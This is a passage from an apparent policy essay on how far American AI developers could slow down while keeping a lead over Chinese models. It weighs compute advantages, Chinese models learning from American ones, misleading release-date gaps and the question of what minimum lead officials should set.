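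Parrack thinks the United States can slow down because its real advantage is compute, which it would keep. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, so a laboratory that gave up some of its lead could still match a Chinese one while spending more on safety. He also warns that a lead in models does not protect a country if a rival can steal the weights.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American ones. If American developers slowed down, Chinese models would have less to learn from, so a month's delay in the United States may shorten the lead by less than a month.

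Holding models back could make the lead appear to shrink even if it hasn't. Suppose release dates show a lag of seven months and the true lag is nine, as ChinaTalk estimates. If American developers then hold their models for six more months and Chinese releases keep to their old schedule, release dates will show a lag of one month, though the true lag will still be nine. Officials who look only at test results might abandon the policy while it was working.

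Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, has a different objection. In Washington she asked people how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, she thinks the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. The required lead then grows with people's fears, which often rest on Chinese advantages that do little for frontier models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the chips to turn the extra power into compute. People also point to researchers returning to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

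Qian is right that Amodei's rule needs a second number, the lead a government wants to keep. The rule only covers how much a country may slow down if it is willing to lose its whole lead, which few officials would accept. Suppose analysts put the lead between five and twelve months, and the government wants to keep at least three. It could slow down by two months if it trusted the low figure and by nine if it trusted the high one. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger, and even nine months is less than that. His plan ends with an agreement that includes China, and without one the lead probably can't provide the time he wants.

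Better evidence could narrow the range of five to twelve months, but officials have to choose the three-month minimum themselves. Publishing it before the next strong Chinese model comes out would make it harder for them to raise later.
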